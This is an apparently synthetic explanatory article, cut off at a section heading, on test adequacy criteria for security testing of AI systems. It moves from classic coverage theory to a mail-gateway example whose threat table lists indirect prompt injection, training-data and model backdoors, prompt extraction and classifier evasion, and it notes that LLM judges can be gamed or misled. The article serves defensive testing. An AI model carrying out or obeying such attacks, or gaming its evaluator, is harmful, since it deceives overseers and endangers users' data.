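# Test adequacy criteria for the security testing of AI systems, symbolic and subsymbolic

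## What it means for security tests to be adequate

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is enough. Software engineers have studied such rules since the 1970s, because sizeable programs have too many possible inputs to test them all and testers must choose a few to represent the rest. The question of whether the tests are enough also arises in the security testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, where the tester tries to find out whether an attacker could make the system leak information, act on false information or stop working.

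Without an adequacy criterion, testers stop for worse reasons. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) cited the software engineer Glenford Myers, who said that testing at the time most often ended when the schedule ran out or when every test ran without detecting an error. Myers called both reasons for stopping meaningless and counterproductive. A tester can always meet the second by writing tests too weak to find anything.

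### A program of two branches

A very small program is enough to fix the terms. Suppose a company owns the domain example.com, and its mail system labels each incoming message by the sender's address:

    if the sender's domain ends in "example.com"
        label the message INTERNAL
    else
        label the message EXTERNAL

The program has two branches, and each run takes one of them. A test is one run on a chosen input, and a test suite is the whole set of tests. A test obligation is one thing the tests must exercise. If the tester decides to exercise every branch, the program has two obligations. Coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test has met. A message from ann@example.com takes the INTERNAL branch and a message from bob@other.org takes the EXTERNAL one, so these two tests reach 100 percent branch coverage. The adequacy criterion is "every branch runs at least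 once", and the suite satisfies it.

None of this shows whether the program behaved correctly. To judge that, the tester needs a test oracle, a means of deciding whether a test passed or failed. The oracle can be company policy, which counts only addresses at example.com itself as internal. Both tests pass under this policy. The tester might have chosen "full branch coverage and no failed test" as the stop rule, a condition, fixed before testing, under which testing may end. The two tests meet that condition, so testing ends and the program goes into service with a vulnerability. Anyone can register the domain evil-example.com, and the program will label mail from it INTERNAL because the domain name also ends in "example.com".

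### The uses of a criterion

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, treats a criterion as a function C of a program p, a specification s (a statement of what the program should do) and a test suite t. When the criterion is used to decide whether to stop testing, C(p, s, t) is either true or false. When it is used to measure adequacy, C(p, s, t) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of branches that ran. A tester can turn the measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold r and accepting any suite that scores at least r. The mathematics does not determine r, so a tester who writes "80 percent coverage" into a plan has made a judgement that needs separate justification.

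A criterion can also help the tester choose the next test. After the message from ann@example.com, branch coverage is 50 percent, and the unmet obligation shows what kind of address to try. Zhu and colleagues add that the criterion determines what the tester has to record. Statement coverage needs a log of which statements ran. A tester who instead plants artificial faults and counts how many the tests detect doesn't need that log, but does need the outputs of the original and altered programs.

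A test suite can be adequate whether or not its tests pass. Weyuker gave a short proof of why adequacy must be separate from passing. Suppose a criterion requires the program to be correct on every test in the suite, and suppose also that adding tests to an adequate suite never makes it inadequate. If the program fails on some input, adding that input to an adequate suite gives a suite that must be adequate by the second assumption but cannot be by the first. So no faulty program could have an adequate suite, and the criterion would be useless for testing them. This is why the stop rule above has one part about coverage and another about failures.

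### What an ideal suite would prove

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, answered with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The theorem requires a criterion that is both reliable and valid. A test suite is adequate if it satisfies the criterion. The criterion is reliable for a program if the program either passes every adequate suite or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some adequate suite can reveal it. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one adequate suite because the criterion is valid, and therefore all of them because the criterion is reliable. So passing a single adequate suite proves that the program has no errors.

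Branch coverage of the address check is valid but not reliable. The suites {ann@example.com, bob@other.org} and {eve@evil-example.com, bob@other.org} both satisfy the criterion, but the first passes and the second fails. Goodenough and Gerhart showed with examples that exercising all statements, all conditions or even all paths through a program usually does not make a test reliable.

Zhu and colleagues recount two results that soon ended the search for an ideal criterion. William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion is at least one of the two for any given program, so either property is of little use on its own. For example, suppose a program has one fault. If no adequate suite reveals it, all adequate suites pass, and the criterion is reliable because they agree, even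 though it misses the fault. If at least one adequate suite reveals the fault, the criterion is valid. Researchers turned to usable approximations of the ideal, and every criterion now in use is one of these.

How poor an approximation can be is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a criterion divides the inputs into parts, part i holds dᵢ inputs of which mᵢ make the program fail, and the tester draws n tests at random from each part. The chance of finding at least one failure is then

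1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − mᵢ/dᵢ)ⁿ

a formula that Zhu and colleagues take from later work by Phyllis Frankl and Weyuker. Say that one in a thousand of the addresses that take the INTERNAL branch is a lookalike. With one random test per branch, the chance of catching the fault is 0.1 percent. With a hundred per branch it is about 9.5 percent. Branch coverage is 100 percent in both cases.

A stricter criterion does not guarantee better fault detection, as Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993. One criterion is stricter than another, or subsumes it, if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, as covering all paths subsumes covering all branches. Hong Zhu later found that the guarantee does hold when the tester picks tests without looking at the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. It no longer holds when the tester builds tests to satisfy the criterion, as happens when the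 criterion guides the choice of the next test. The tests that raise a coverage figure with the least effort are addresses like Ann's and Bob's.

### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker proposed eight axioms that any sensible adequacy criterion must satisfy, even if no criterion can be ideal. Four are modest: every program must have some adequate suite, the criterion must not always require every possible input, adding tests to an adequate suite must not make it inadequate, and an empty suite is never adequate.

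Even the first of these is a real constraint. Many programs contain branches or paths that no input can reach, and no algorithm can find them all. A tester who sees 80 percent branch coverage therefore cannot tell whether the other 20 percent needs more tests or can never run. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) redefines a family of criteria to avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues report that, in two groups of programs Weyuker examined, an average of 49 and 56 percent of the paths that one such criterion required were impossible to execute.

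Under the other four axioms, a test suite that is adequate for one piece of code may not be adequate for another. Two programs may need different tests even if they compute the same results by different means, or if they have the same structure and differ only in their constants and operators. A suite that is adequate for a whole program may also be inadequate for its parts. Weyuker gives the example of a program that only ever passes sorted data to its sorting routine, so no test of the whole program makes the routine sort anything.

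The last axiom concerns the opposite direction, from tested parts to a tested whole. Weyuker's example joins two small programs. The first outputs 0 for inputs below 11 and 1 otherwise. The second takes that result and outputs 0 if it is 0 and 1 if it is anything else. The inputs 10 and 11 exercise both paths of each program, but only two of the four nominal paths through the joined program. The other two paths are impossible, so the example also shows that path coverage can require tests that cannot exist. Branch coverage has the opposite problem of requiring too little. It counts the joined program as tested because its parts are, which Weyuker considered a flaw because it implies that integration needs no tests.

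Richard Hamlet, and separately Stuart Zweben and John Gourlay, objected in 1989 that the axioms fail to distinguish between most criteria. By then, Weyuker had added three more in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* to exclude several unsuitable notions of adequacy. The objection seems fair up to a point. The axioms can rule out a bad criterion, but a criterion that satisfies them all may still miss an important fault.

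### What an attacker changes

Ordinary testing can lean on the way people normally use a program. Zhu and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, the cost-weighted failure rate

C = ∑ᵢ cᵢ pᵢ uᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that an input falls in part i, uᵢ the chance that the program fails on such an input, and cᵢ the cost of the failure. If one message in a million comes from a lookalike domain and the address check mislabels all of them, its average failure rate is one in a million. Most companies would accept that.

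An attacker who knows about the fault sends only lookalike addresses, so the check fails every time. In the formula, the attacker chooses pᵢ and puts all the weight where cᵢuᵢ is largest, so the relevant quantity is a maximum rather than a mean. This makes it unreliable to spread tests in proportion to cᵢpᵢ, which is the best plan under the formula's model when tests have found no failures. A security tester who took pᵢ from last year's mail logs would run almost no tests on lookalike domains.

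Weyuker argued in 1986 that a test adequacy criterion should ignore the expected use of a program, because features that are "never going to be used" tend to end up being used. She did not have attackers in mind, but the argument is stronger for security, where an attacker may look for those features on purpose. She also drew tests only from inputs for which the specification defines a result, because she saw little point in testing where any output is acceptable. This restriction suits security less well. An address with two @ signs may lie outside a mail program's specification, but an attacker can still send it. A specification for security testing therefore has to state an acceptable outcome for everything an attacker can submit, even if that outcome is simply to refuse the input.

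### Written rules and learned weights

So far, the thing under test has been a program that people wrote and can read, but much of a modern AI system is not such a program. A symbolic component is one whose behaviour people have written down as explicit rules, logic or a knowledge base. A subsymbolic component, such as a neural network, is one whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. This difference matters for testing because a tester can read and list written rules, whereas a learned weight has no meaning on its own.

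A toy network in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. It takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Each neuron in its hidden layers multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. One neuron in the first hidden layer has the weights 0 and −2. For the inputs 0 and 1 its sum is −2, so it passes on zero. Because neither input can be negative, the sum can never be above zero, and the neuron always passes on zero. Its connections to the next layer therefore have no effect, which nobody could tell from their weights of −7, 6 and 4 alone. A criterion that required every neuron to become active would have no adequate test suite for this network, just as a criterion that required every branch to run would have none for a program with an unreachable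 branch.

The definition of adequacy carries over to neural networks. Huang and colleagues adapted the 1997 version by replacing the program with a network and pairing it with a set of test objectives. However, a network has no readable list from which to draw those objectives.

A company mail gateway, invented for illustration, has components of both kinds:

- A rule engine decides access: who may write to which mailbox, which attachments may pass, and which tools the assistant may use.
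- A neural classifier gives each message a score for phishing, the attempt to trick a reader into handing over passwords or money.
- An assistant built on a language model, a neural network trained on text, reads employees' mail on their behalf and calls tools, for example to search files or send a reply.

The rule engine is symbolic, and the address check above could be one of its rules. The classifier and the assistant are subsymbolic. The gateway as a whole is a hybrid system because these parts act on each other's output. For example, a rule may quarantine any message with a high phishing score. If the engine holds 400 rules, a tester can print them and assign an obligation to each. The classifier may have millions of weights, and printing them would not help the tester. Its average accuracy is also weak evidence of security, since neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, which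 are inputs with small changes, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that cause a wrong answer.

### Four difficulties named in 2019

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, set up a group on securing AI that first met in October 2019. One of the group's first plans was to write guidelines for security testing of symbolic and subsymbolic AI, including adequacy criteria. A statement that December (ETSI, 2019) gave four reasons why such testing differs from testing traditional software, though they do not all apply to the same components.

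ETSI lists the difference between symbolic AI, subsymbolic AI and traditional systems first, but gives no argument for it. The distinction holds up, for different reasons in each case. A rule engine is a general program that reads rules from a file, so a few messages may run every branch of its code while leaving hundreds of rules unused. The tester has to count rules instead of lines of code, and then the older theory applies with little change. With the classifier, one message may run nearly every line, because the code does the same multiplications whatever the message contains. Code coverage is therefore almost worthless for the classifier, and there is no list of rules to count instead.

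ETSI's next difficulty was "non-determinism", which it explained by systems that learn as they run and whose security may degrade as a result. This explanation conflates change over time with randomness. Both kinds of component change over time, since administrators edit the rule engine and engineers retrain the classifier. After either change, the verdict C(p, s, t) applies only to the old p, and Weyuker's axioms do not justify carrying it over to the new one. A tester can reuse more earlier results after a rule edit, because the edited file shows which rules changed (though a change to one rule can alter the effect of others), while retraining may shift almost every weight at once. Randomness can occur without any such change. A classifier with fixed weights will normally give the same message the same score tomorrow, but the assistant, if it picks its words partly by chance, may answer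 the same message in two ways within a minute without having learned anything in between. One passed test is then weak evidence about the next run.

The third difficulty is the test oracle problem, which is that testers do not know all the expected results in advance. It affects every part of the gateway, but to different degrees. For the rule engine, the written policy usually determines the expected result, unless it does not cover the case or is itself mistaken. For the classifier, someone has to judge whether a message is phishing, and people disagree about borderline cases. For the assistant, a long message has no single correct summary, but a tester can still check something narrower, such as whether the assistant sent a file outside the company. The problem is sometimes smaller in security testing than in quality testing, because a forbidden event can be easier to specify than a good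 answer.

Only the last difficulty is, by definition, specific to one kind of component. ETSI wrote that training data forms the behaviour of subsymbolic AI and that tampering with such data was already a demonstrated route of attack. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) therefore concluded that security testing should extend to the training data. Data shapes rule engines too, since many of them load lists of blocked domains from outside suppliers, and an attacker who corrupts the list changes what the gateway lets through. But each entry in the list remains readable, so a tester can find the bad one and delete it. A few poisoned messages among the classifier's training examples slightly change the finished network's weights, without leaving an entry that a tester could find there.

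## Listing what must be tested and how success is judged

The gateway's classifier and assistant have no written rules from which to derive test obligations, so the tester must derive them from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The tester turns each plausible attack into an obligation.

### From a threat model to obligations

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Three of the goals are familiar from other security work: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results (an integrity violation) and extracting private information. The fourth, misuse, means getting a generative system to produce output that its owner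 has tried to restrict.

To build the list, the tester takes one component at a time, writes down who can put data into it and at what stage, and asks which goals each of those people could pursue. Three components, four goals and two stages (before use and in use) give 24 combinations, and distinguishing between kinds of access would give more. Some combinations have little or nothing to test. For example, misuse hardly applies to a classifier that outputs only a score. The table below gives ten obligations for the gateway, and a real plan would have more.

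| No. | Component | Attacker's goal | Access | Stage | Test obligation | NIST entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule engine | Pass outside mail off as INTERNAL | Can register a domain and send mail | In use | Send mail from lookalike domains | None |
| 2 | Rule engine | Get mail from a blocked domain delivered | Can edit the outside supplier's blocklist | Update | Load a list with an entry missing | None |
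| 3 | Classifier | Get phishing delivered | Can send mail and see whether it arrives | In use | Reword phishing messages until the score drops | Black-box evasion (.025) |
| 4 | Classifier | Get phishing with a secret phrase delivered | Can add training messages and send mail | Training and use | Plant the phrase in training data, then send phishing that contains it | Backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| 5 | Classifier | Make the filter quarantine genuine mail | Can add training messages | Training | Retrain on mislabelled messages and count the genuine mail lost | Data poisoning (.013) |
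| 6 | Classifier | Learn whether a message was in the training data | Can submit messages and read scores | In use | Compare scores for messages inside and outside the training data | Membership inference (.033) |
| 7 | Assistant | Obtain a confidential file | Can send text that the assistant will read | In use | Hide an instruction to find and forward a file | Indirect prompt injection (.015) |
| 8 | Assistant | Get an employee to pay the wrong account | Can send text that the assistant will read | In use | Hide an instruction to change the account number in a summary | Indirect prompt injection (.015) |
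| 9 | Assistant | Read the developer's hidden instructions | Is an employee who uses the assistant | In use | Ask for the instructions in many ways | Prompt extraction (.035) |
| 10 | Assistant | Control its behaviour with a trigger | Supplies the model | Before purchase | Search the delivered model for triggers | Model poisoning (.051) |

Testing the fourth obligation requires access to both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. A backdoor attack plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data. If one team tests the training data and another tests the live filter, neither may carry out the whole attack. Tests of training-stage attacks also need a separate copy of the classifier, because testers should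 not poison the one that filters the company's mail. Researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on spam classifiers as early as 2008.

The table leaves out the attacker's knowledge, which a full plan should record for each obligation. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a black-box attack little or nothing beyond its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. The company has its own classifier's weights, so it can test the third obligation with more knowledge than an outsider would have, but it may have only query access to a supplier-hosted assistant model. A classifier that resists black-box attacks may still fail against a better-informed attacker. A black-box attacker can also learn more about a model by reconstructing it from its answers. This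 is called model extraction, and it is often a first step towards a white-box attack.

Coverage depends on what the tester puts on the list. A suite that meets eight of these ten obligations has 80 percent coverage. If the tester deletes the two unmet obligations as unrealistic, coverage rises to 100 percent with no new tests. Testers should therefore keep rejected rows in the plan and give a reason for each rejection.

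### Checking the list against public catalogues

Vassilev and colleagues index 23 numbered attacks under five headings, which makes it easy to look for missing rows. They leave out conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platform that runs the AI, and flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The two rule-engine rows therefore have no NIST entry. The taxonomy also excludes attacks in which someone steals an administrator's password and rewrites the rules.

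The index leaves out some of what the text covers. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction for generative systems, but the index lists it only under predictive ones (those that classify or forecast), so a tester who copied the generative half would miss it when testing the assistant. NIST's publication page for their report has also carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on the page where the index begins. Testers should check the entries against the text before using them as a denominator.

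ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, covers attackers' tactics and techniques and the measures against them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call traditional cybersecurity models essential but say that they miss attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS therefore adds to a conventional threat list but cannot replace it. It is particularly useful for attacks that take several steps. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and identified "chokepoint" techniques on which adversaries rely. If several routes to a confidential file pass through the same step, that step deserves more tests, even if it has only one line in a table.

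ATLAS also changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for version 5.0.0, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. If all 66 earlier techniques are among the 84, a suite that covered every technique in the old version covers less than 79 percent of the new one, even though neither the suite nor the gateway has changed. Any claim to have covered ATLAS therefore needs a version number. Version 5.0.0 also added a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so the catalogue is a poor guide to attacks that nobody has yet shown to work.

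ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) is more useful for structuring the table than for filling it. An ontology is a set of concepts and the relations between them. In this one, a threat agent carries out an attack on a weakness to exploit a vulnerability. The specification divides attacks on models into those that make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, which correspond to the gateway's third, fifth and sixth obligations. It also explains that a simple tree of threats is not enough, because an attacker may have to intercept data before impersonating someone, and a tree does not easily express that dependence.

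ETSI's ontology reproduces a general threat tree in which "masquerade" fits the lookalike domain better than anything in NIST's index. It refers readers to another ETSI report for specific ways to compromise an AI component. It also covers only software for specific, predefined reasoning tasks, a description that awkwardly fits an assistant that reads any text and chooses its own tool calls.

OWASP, a software security organisation, has a list of risks for that kind of assistant, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes as the ten most critical. They include goal hijacking, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The last of these can help testers think of the eighth obligation, where the assistant makes no forbidden tool call but gives an employee a false account number. According to TechRepublic's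 *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP drew the list from real incidents rather than theory. This makes it a good starting point, but it is not enough on its own, because ten entries cannot cover everything and an incident can influence the list only after it comes to light. The list is also little help with the classifier, because it is about agents.

The tester should therefore combine the catalogues and then add outcomes particular to the company. For example, a public catalogue can list the risk that hidden text may redirect an assistant, but the tester has to add that an employee at this company may approve a payment based on a summary.

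### Combinations of values

The seventh obligation, to hide an instruction in text that the assistant will read, still leaves many tests to choose from. Suppose the hostile text arrives in a file and the tester varies four parameters:

- Source: a stranger's email, a supplier's hijacked account, a shared folder or a website.
- Attacker's goal: to leak a file, falsify a summary or send a message in the employee's name.
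- Language: English, German or Japanese.
- File format: plain text, HTML, PDF, Word or a scanned image.

The second goal belongs to the eighth obligation and the third would be a new row, so one set of tests can serve several obligations. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every combination of a few values appears somewhere in the suite. With pairwise coverage, every value of one parameter must meet every value of each other parameter at least once. The number of pairs is

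4×3 + 4×3 + 4×5 + 3×3 + 3×5 + 3×5 = 83

Each test contains six pairs, one for each choice of two parameters. Only one of the six combines a source with a format, and there are 20 such pairs, so covering all 83 pairs takes at least 20 tests.

Twenty tests, in place of 180, are also enough for every pair to appear at least once. To construct them, the tester numbers the sources from 0 to 3, the formats from 0 to 4, and the goals and languages from 0 to 2, then writes one test for each source s and format f. The test's goal is the remainder when f + s is divided by 3, and its language is the remainder when f + 2s is divided by 3.

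ETSI's *Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS); AI Testing* (2025) explains why pairwise testing is a common starting point, rather than testing every combination of parameters. Many software failures come from interactions between parameters, and interactions between two parameters tend to be the most important for finding defects. Testers can cover interactions between three or more parameters where they have a specific concern.

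Pairwise testing can easily miss a fault that needs three values at once. For example, the assistant might refuse hostile instructions in English scans and in Japanese PDFs but obey a Japanese scan that asks for a file. This fault depends on format, language and goal together. The four parameters yield 201 such triples, and the 20 tests above cover 67 of them, or one third. Covering every triple would take at least 60 tests. If the fault also depended on the source, only one of the 180 combinations would reveal it, and the chance that the 20 tests included it would be one in nine.

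A more serious limitation is that the assistant may react to something the tester did not make a parameter. Two Japanese scans with the same source and goal can differ in wording, and one may succeed where the other fails. The assistant may also respond differently to the same file on a second run, so results from a single run are subject to sampling error. A suite can cover all 180 combinations and still contain only one weak attack for each.

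ETSI's report on AI testing says that the inputs of a machine-learning system usually have too many parameters and values for direct combinatorial testing, even when the input space is small. The tester first has to divide the inputs into a manageable model of typical situations, risks and sources of noise. Full coverage then means covering everything in that model, and its value depends on whether the model includes the differences that matter to an attacker.

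Testers can apply the same measure to existing data. If the company describes each of the classifier's training messages by the same kinds of parameter, it can count how many pairs occur and see which are missing. A classifier trained without any German phishing messages in scanned images may still recognise one, but testers can use the missing pairs to decide what to test first. ETSI cites work by Gladisch and colleagues that uses a model of the domain to generate training, validation and test sets, and considers this approach especially useful for synthetic data.

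The failure rate of a combinatorial suite does not estimate the failure rate in use. Each file format appears in four of the 20 tests. If the assistant fails on every scanned image and on nothing else, the suite has a failure rate of 20 percent. If scans make up 1 percent of ordinary files, the rate in ordinary use would be about 1 percent. ETSI recommends reweighting the results to reflect the real distribution. This is right for estimating ordinary reliability but not for security, because an attacker who knew of the weakness would send only scans.

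### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The tester needs a test oracle to count the attacks that worked. The oracle for the classifier and the assistant often has to work without a known right answer.

The simplest solution is to check an explicit security property, something that must hold whatever the right answer is. A crude example in ETSI's 2024 report on security testing is a check for NaN ("not a number"), the value some programs return when a calculation has no valid numerical result. A tester can tell that NaN is wrong without knowing a message's correct phishing score. For the seventh obligation, the tester can put a made-up string in a confidential file and search for it in everything the assistant sends out. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar use of "canaries", easily recognised artificial examples that researchers insert into training data to measure what a model has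 memorised.

A property check misses whatever the property does not cover. If the assistant translated or encoded the string, a search for the original would find nothing. The assistant might also give an employee a false account number without sending anything outside the company. A loosely written property can also produce false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models reveal information such as email addresses at rates above 8 percent, but may attribute it to the wrong person. An oracle that counted every such answer as an accurate disclosure would overstate what an attacker had learned.

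When no property is available, the tester can use differential testing, which means giving the same input to two systems with the same function and comparing their outputs. A disagreement suggests that at least one of the systems is wrong. ETSI gives the example of one network, with the same weights, running on two software frameworks. This is a good way to find a programming error in a framework, but not an attack on the weights, because both copies use the same weights.

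Separately trained classifiers are a better comparison, but they can still make the same error. ETSI notes that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures or training sets. A disguised phishing message that gets past the company's classifier may get past the reference classifier too, and the oracle will then report a pass. An ordinary bug may be less likely to appear in both systems, so differential testing is weaker against attackers than its record on ordinary software might suggest. To test the assistant this way, the tester would have to compare tool calls rather than wording, since two good summaries of the same message will rarely be identical.

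Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. In ETSI's example, a tester who does not know the value of sin x can still check that it equals sin(x + 2π). Similarly, changing the recipient's name in a message should barely change the phishing score the classifier gives it. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the tester has found a weakness without deciding whether the message was phishing.

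The oracle fails if the classifier is wrong about both versions, since two low scores for the same phishing message satisfy the relation. It also fails if the relation is false, which is an easy mistake to make. ETSI gives the example that flipping an image of a handwritten digit horizontally or vertically should not change the predicted digit. But a mirrored 2 looks much like a 5, so if the classifier changed its answer, the change might be reasonable. A tester who assumes that translating a phishing message preserves the correct verdict has to check that the translation has not removed the deception.

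Statistical oracles judge many outputs together and give a probability, with an estimate of the chance of error, rather than a firm pass or fail. A tester could measure how often the assistant contacts outside addresses when it reads harmless mail, then check whether the rate rises with hostile mail. ETSI considers such oracles useful when the statistical properties of the data are known. However, an attacker can choose inputs that lack those properties, and a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase may leave the overall figures almost unchanged. ETSI's later guidance that a single unexpected result need not indicate a failure is reasonable for classification accuracy but wrong for confidentiality, because disclosing a confidential file even once is a failure.

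The last option is to have a language model act as judge. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated attack testing in which one model writes attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the target's answers. A judge can assess things that a string search cannot, such as whether a summary misleads the reader, and it can do so for thousands of outputs. It can also wrongly pass or fail an answer. Some attack methods measure success with a much simpler automatic test, which checks whether the answer begins with "Sure". This test can count harmless answers as successful attacks and miss harmful answers that begin differently. A language model can look beyond the first word, but it may still mistake an answer that only appears to comply for one that does.

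Including the judge in the attack loop creates two further problems. If the attacking model is trained to satisfy the judge, it may learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores as successful attacks. The judge also reads text that the attack has influenced. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A judge built on the same technology has the same weakness, so hostile text might cause it to report that nothing happened. Where possible, testers should rely on tool logs to establish what the assistant did and use the judge to interpret meaning.

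### Correcting an imperfect judge

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the test oracle counts as successful, so an error in the oracle becomes an error in the rate. Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of genuine successes that it flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines the successes it catches with its false alarms:

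observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 12 percent of attacks as successful. The estimated true success rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, which is about 9.3 percent. In 1,000 attempts, this means about 93 successes, of which the judge flags 75 and misses 19 after rounding. It also flags about 45 of the 907 failed attempts, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

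If the same judge flags 5 percent of attacks, the estimate is zero, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5 percent even if every attack had failed. An observed rate of 3 percent gives a negative estimate. The true rate cannot be negative, so either chance has affected the count or the assumed specificity is too low. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a judge flags successful and failed attacks equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

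At low success rates, the estimate depends heavily on specificity because failed attacks greatly outnumber successful ones. With an observed rate of 12 percent, raising the specificity from 0.93 to 0.97 increases the estimate from 6.8 to 11.7 percent, while raising the sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.85 lowers it only from 10.0 to 8.8 percent. A tester who reports a corrected rate should therefore say how the judge's accuracy was measured and on how many cases.

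The tester can measure the judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. A sample of only flagged outputs is not enough, because it contains none of the successes the judge missed. A random sample may contain too few successes to measure sensitivity well. If 2 percent of attacks succeed, 200 outputs will contain about four successes. The tester can add known successes to the sample, but obvious ones will make the judge look better than it is.

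False alarms are easier to correct than missed successes. In the example, people can read all 120 flagged outputs and confirm about 75. If they make no mistakes, dividing 75 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives about 94 successes in 1,000 attempts, which is close to the earlier estimate and doesn't depend on the specificity. Finding missed successes takes far more reading because they are among the 880 unflagged outputs. Under a stop rule that requires no successful attacks, if only one attack in the suite succeeds, this judge has a 20 percent chance of missing it and reporting a clean result.

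The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the outputs being counted. A judge calibrated on English answers may miss more successes in Japanese, so each language may need its own figures. A change to the assistant can cause the same problem. Suppose the company installs a defence that makes leaks more subtle but no less frequent, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. With the true rate still at 9.3 percent, the observed rate falls from 12 to 9.2 percent. Unless the tester remeasures the judge's accuracy, the defence will appear to have cut successful attacks by almost a quarter.

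## Testing rule-based and logical components

A tester can count the rules in the gateway's rule engine. Most of the evidence on how useful this is comes from access-control policies, which are sets of rules that permit or deny requests, much like the gateway's.

### Counting rules and conditions

Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, proposed what they believed were the first coverage measures for access control policies. They worked with XACML, a standard language for access rules. An XACML rule has an effect (permit or deny), a target that specifies which requests it applies to, and sometimes a further condition. Rule coverage is the share of rules whose target matches at least one test request. Condition coverage is the share of possible condition outcomes that occur during testing, counting true and false separately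 for each condition.

Even this simple count can find gaps in handwritten tests. Martin and colleagues applied it to the policy of a conference paper review system, where 11 handwritten requests covered 11 of the 15 rules. None of the requests tested whether the committee's chair could read papers, and none triggered the last rule, which denies any request that reaches it. Of the 234 policies they measured in a public collection of XACML test policies, 172 had full rule coverage but only 50% condition coverage. Many of these had one rule and one request, so the tests included no request to which the rule should not apply.

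"Rule coverage" has more than one meaning. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018), in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, count a rule as covered only if it takes effect, with both its target and its condition true. Suppose a rule permits attachments from suppliers on condition that they are smaller than 10 MB. A 20 MB attachment from a supplier covers this rule under the 2006 definition but not under the 2018 one. Testers who report 100 percent rule coverage should state which definition they used.

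The measure also applies, with some changes, to other symbolic components. An expert system chains its rules, so one rule's conclusion becomes another's premise. One rule in the gateway might conclude that a sender is a supplier, and another might let suppliers send invoices to the accounts department. Tests can fire each rule separately without ever firing the two in sequence. A tester can therefore add an obligation for each link between a conclusion and a rule that uses it.

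A Prolog program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means searching for a proof of a query. In *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing*, Efremidis, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found that tools for measuring coverage of logic programs were still scarce. Their tool makes small changes to the program and checks whether the tests fail, instead of recording which rules ran.

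Answer-set programs differ even more from ordinary code, because their rules describe what an acceptable solution looks like and a solver finds sets of facts that fit. The rules have no order of execution, so there are no branches or paths to cover. *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited* (2024) credits Janhunen and colleagues with the first systematic approach to testing these programs, in 2010, which included coverage measures. Later experiments found that random testing catches errors quite well if it uses enough admissible inputs. Another study, from 2012, supported the small-scope hypothesis that small inputs can expose most faults. For an access policy, this suggests testing every arrangement of three users and two mailboxes before building one large, realistic example. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it can miss a fault that needs twenty nested user groups, which an attacker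 could create deliberately.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

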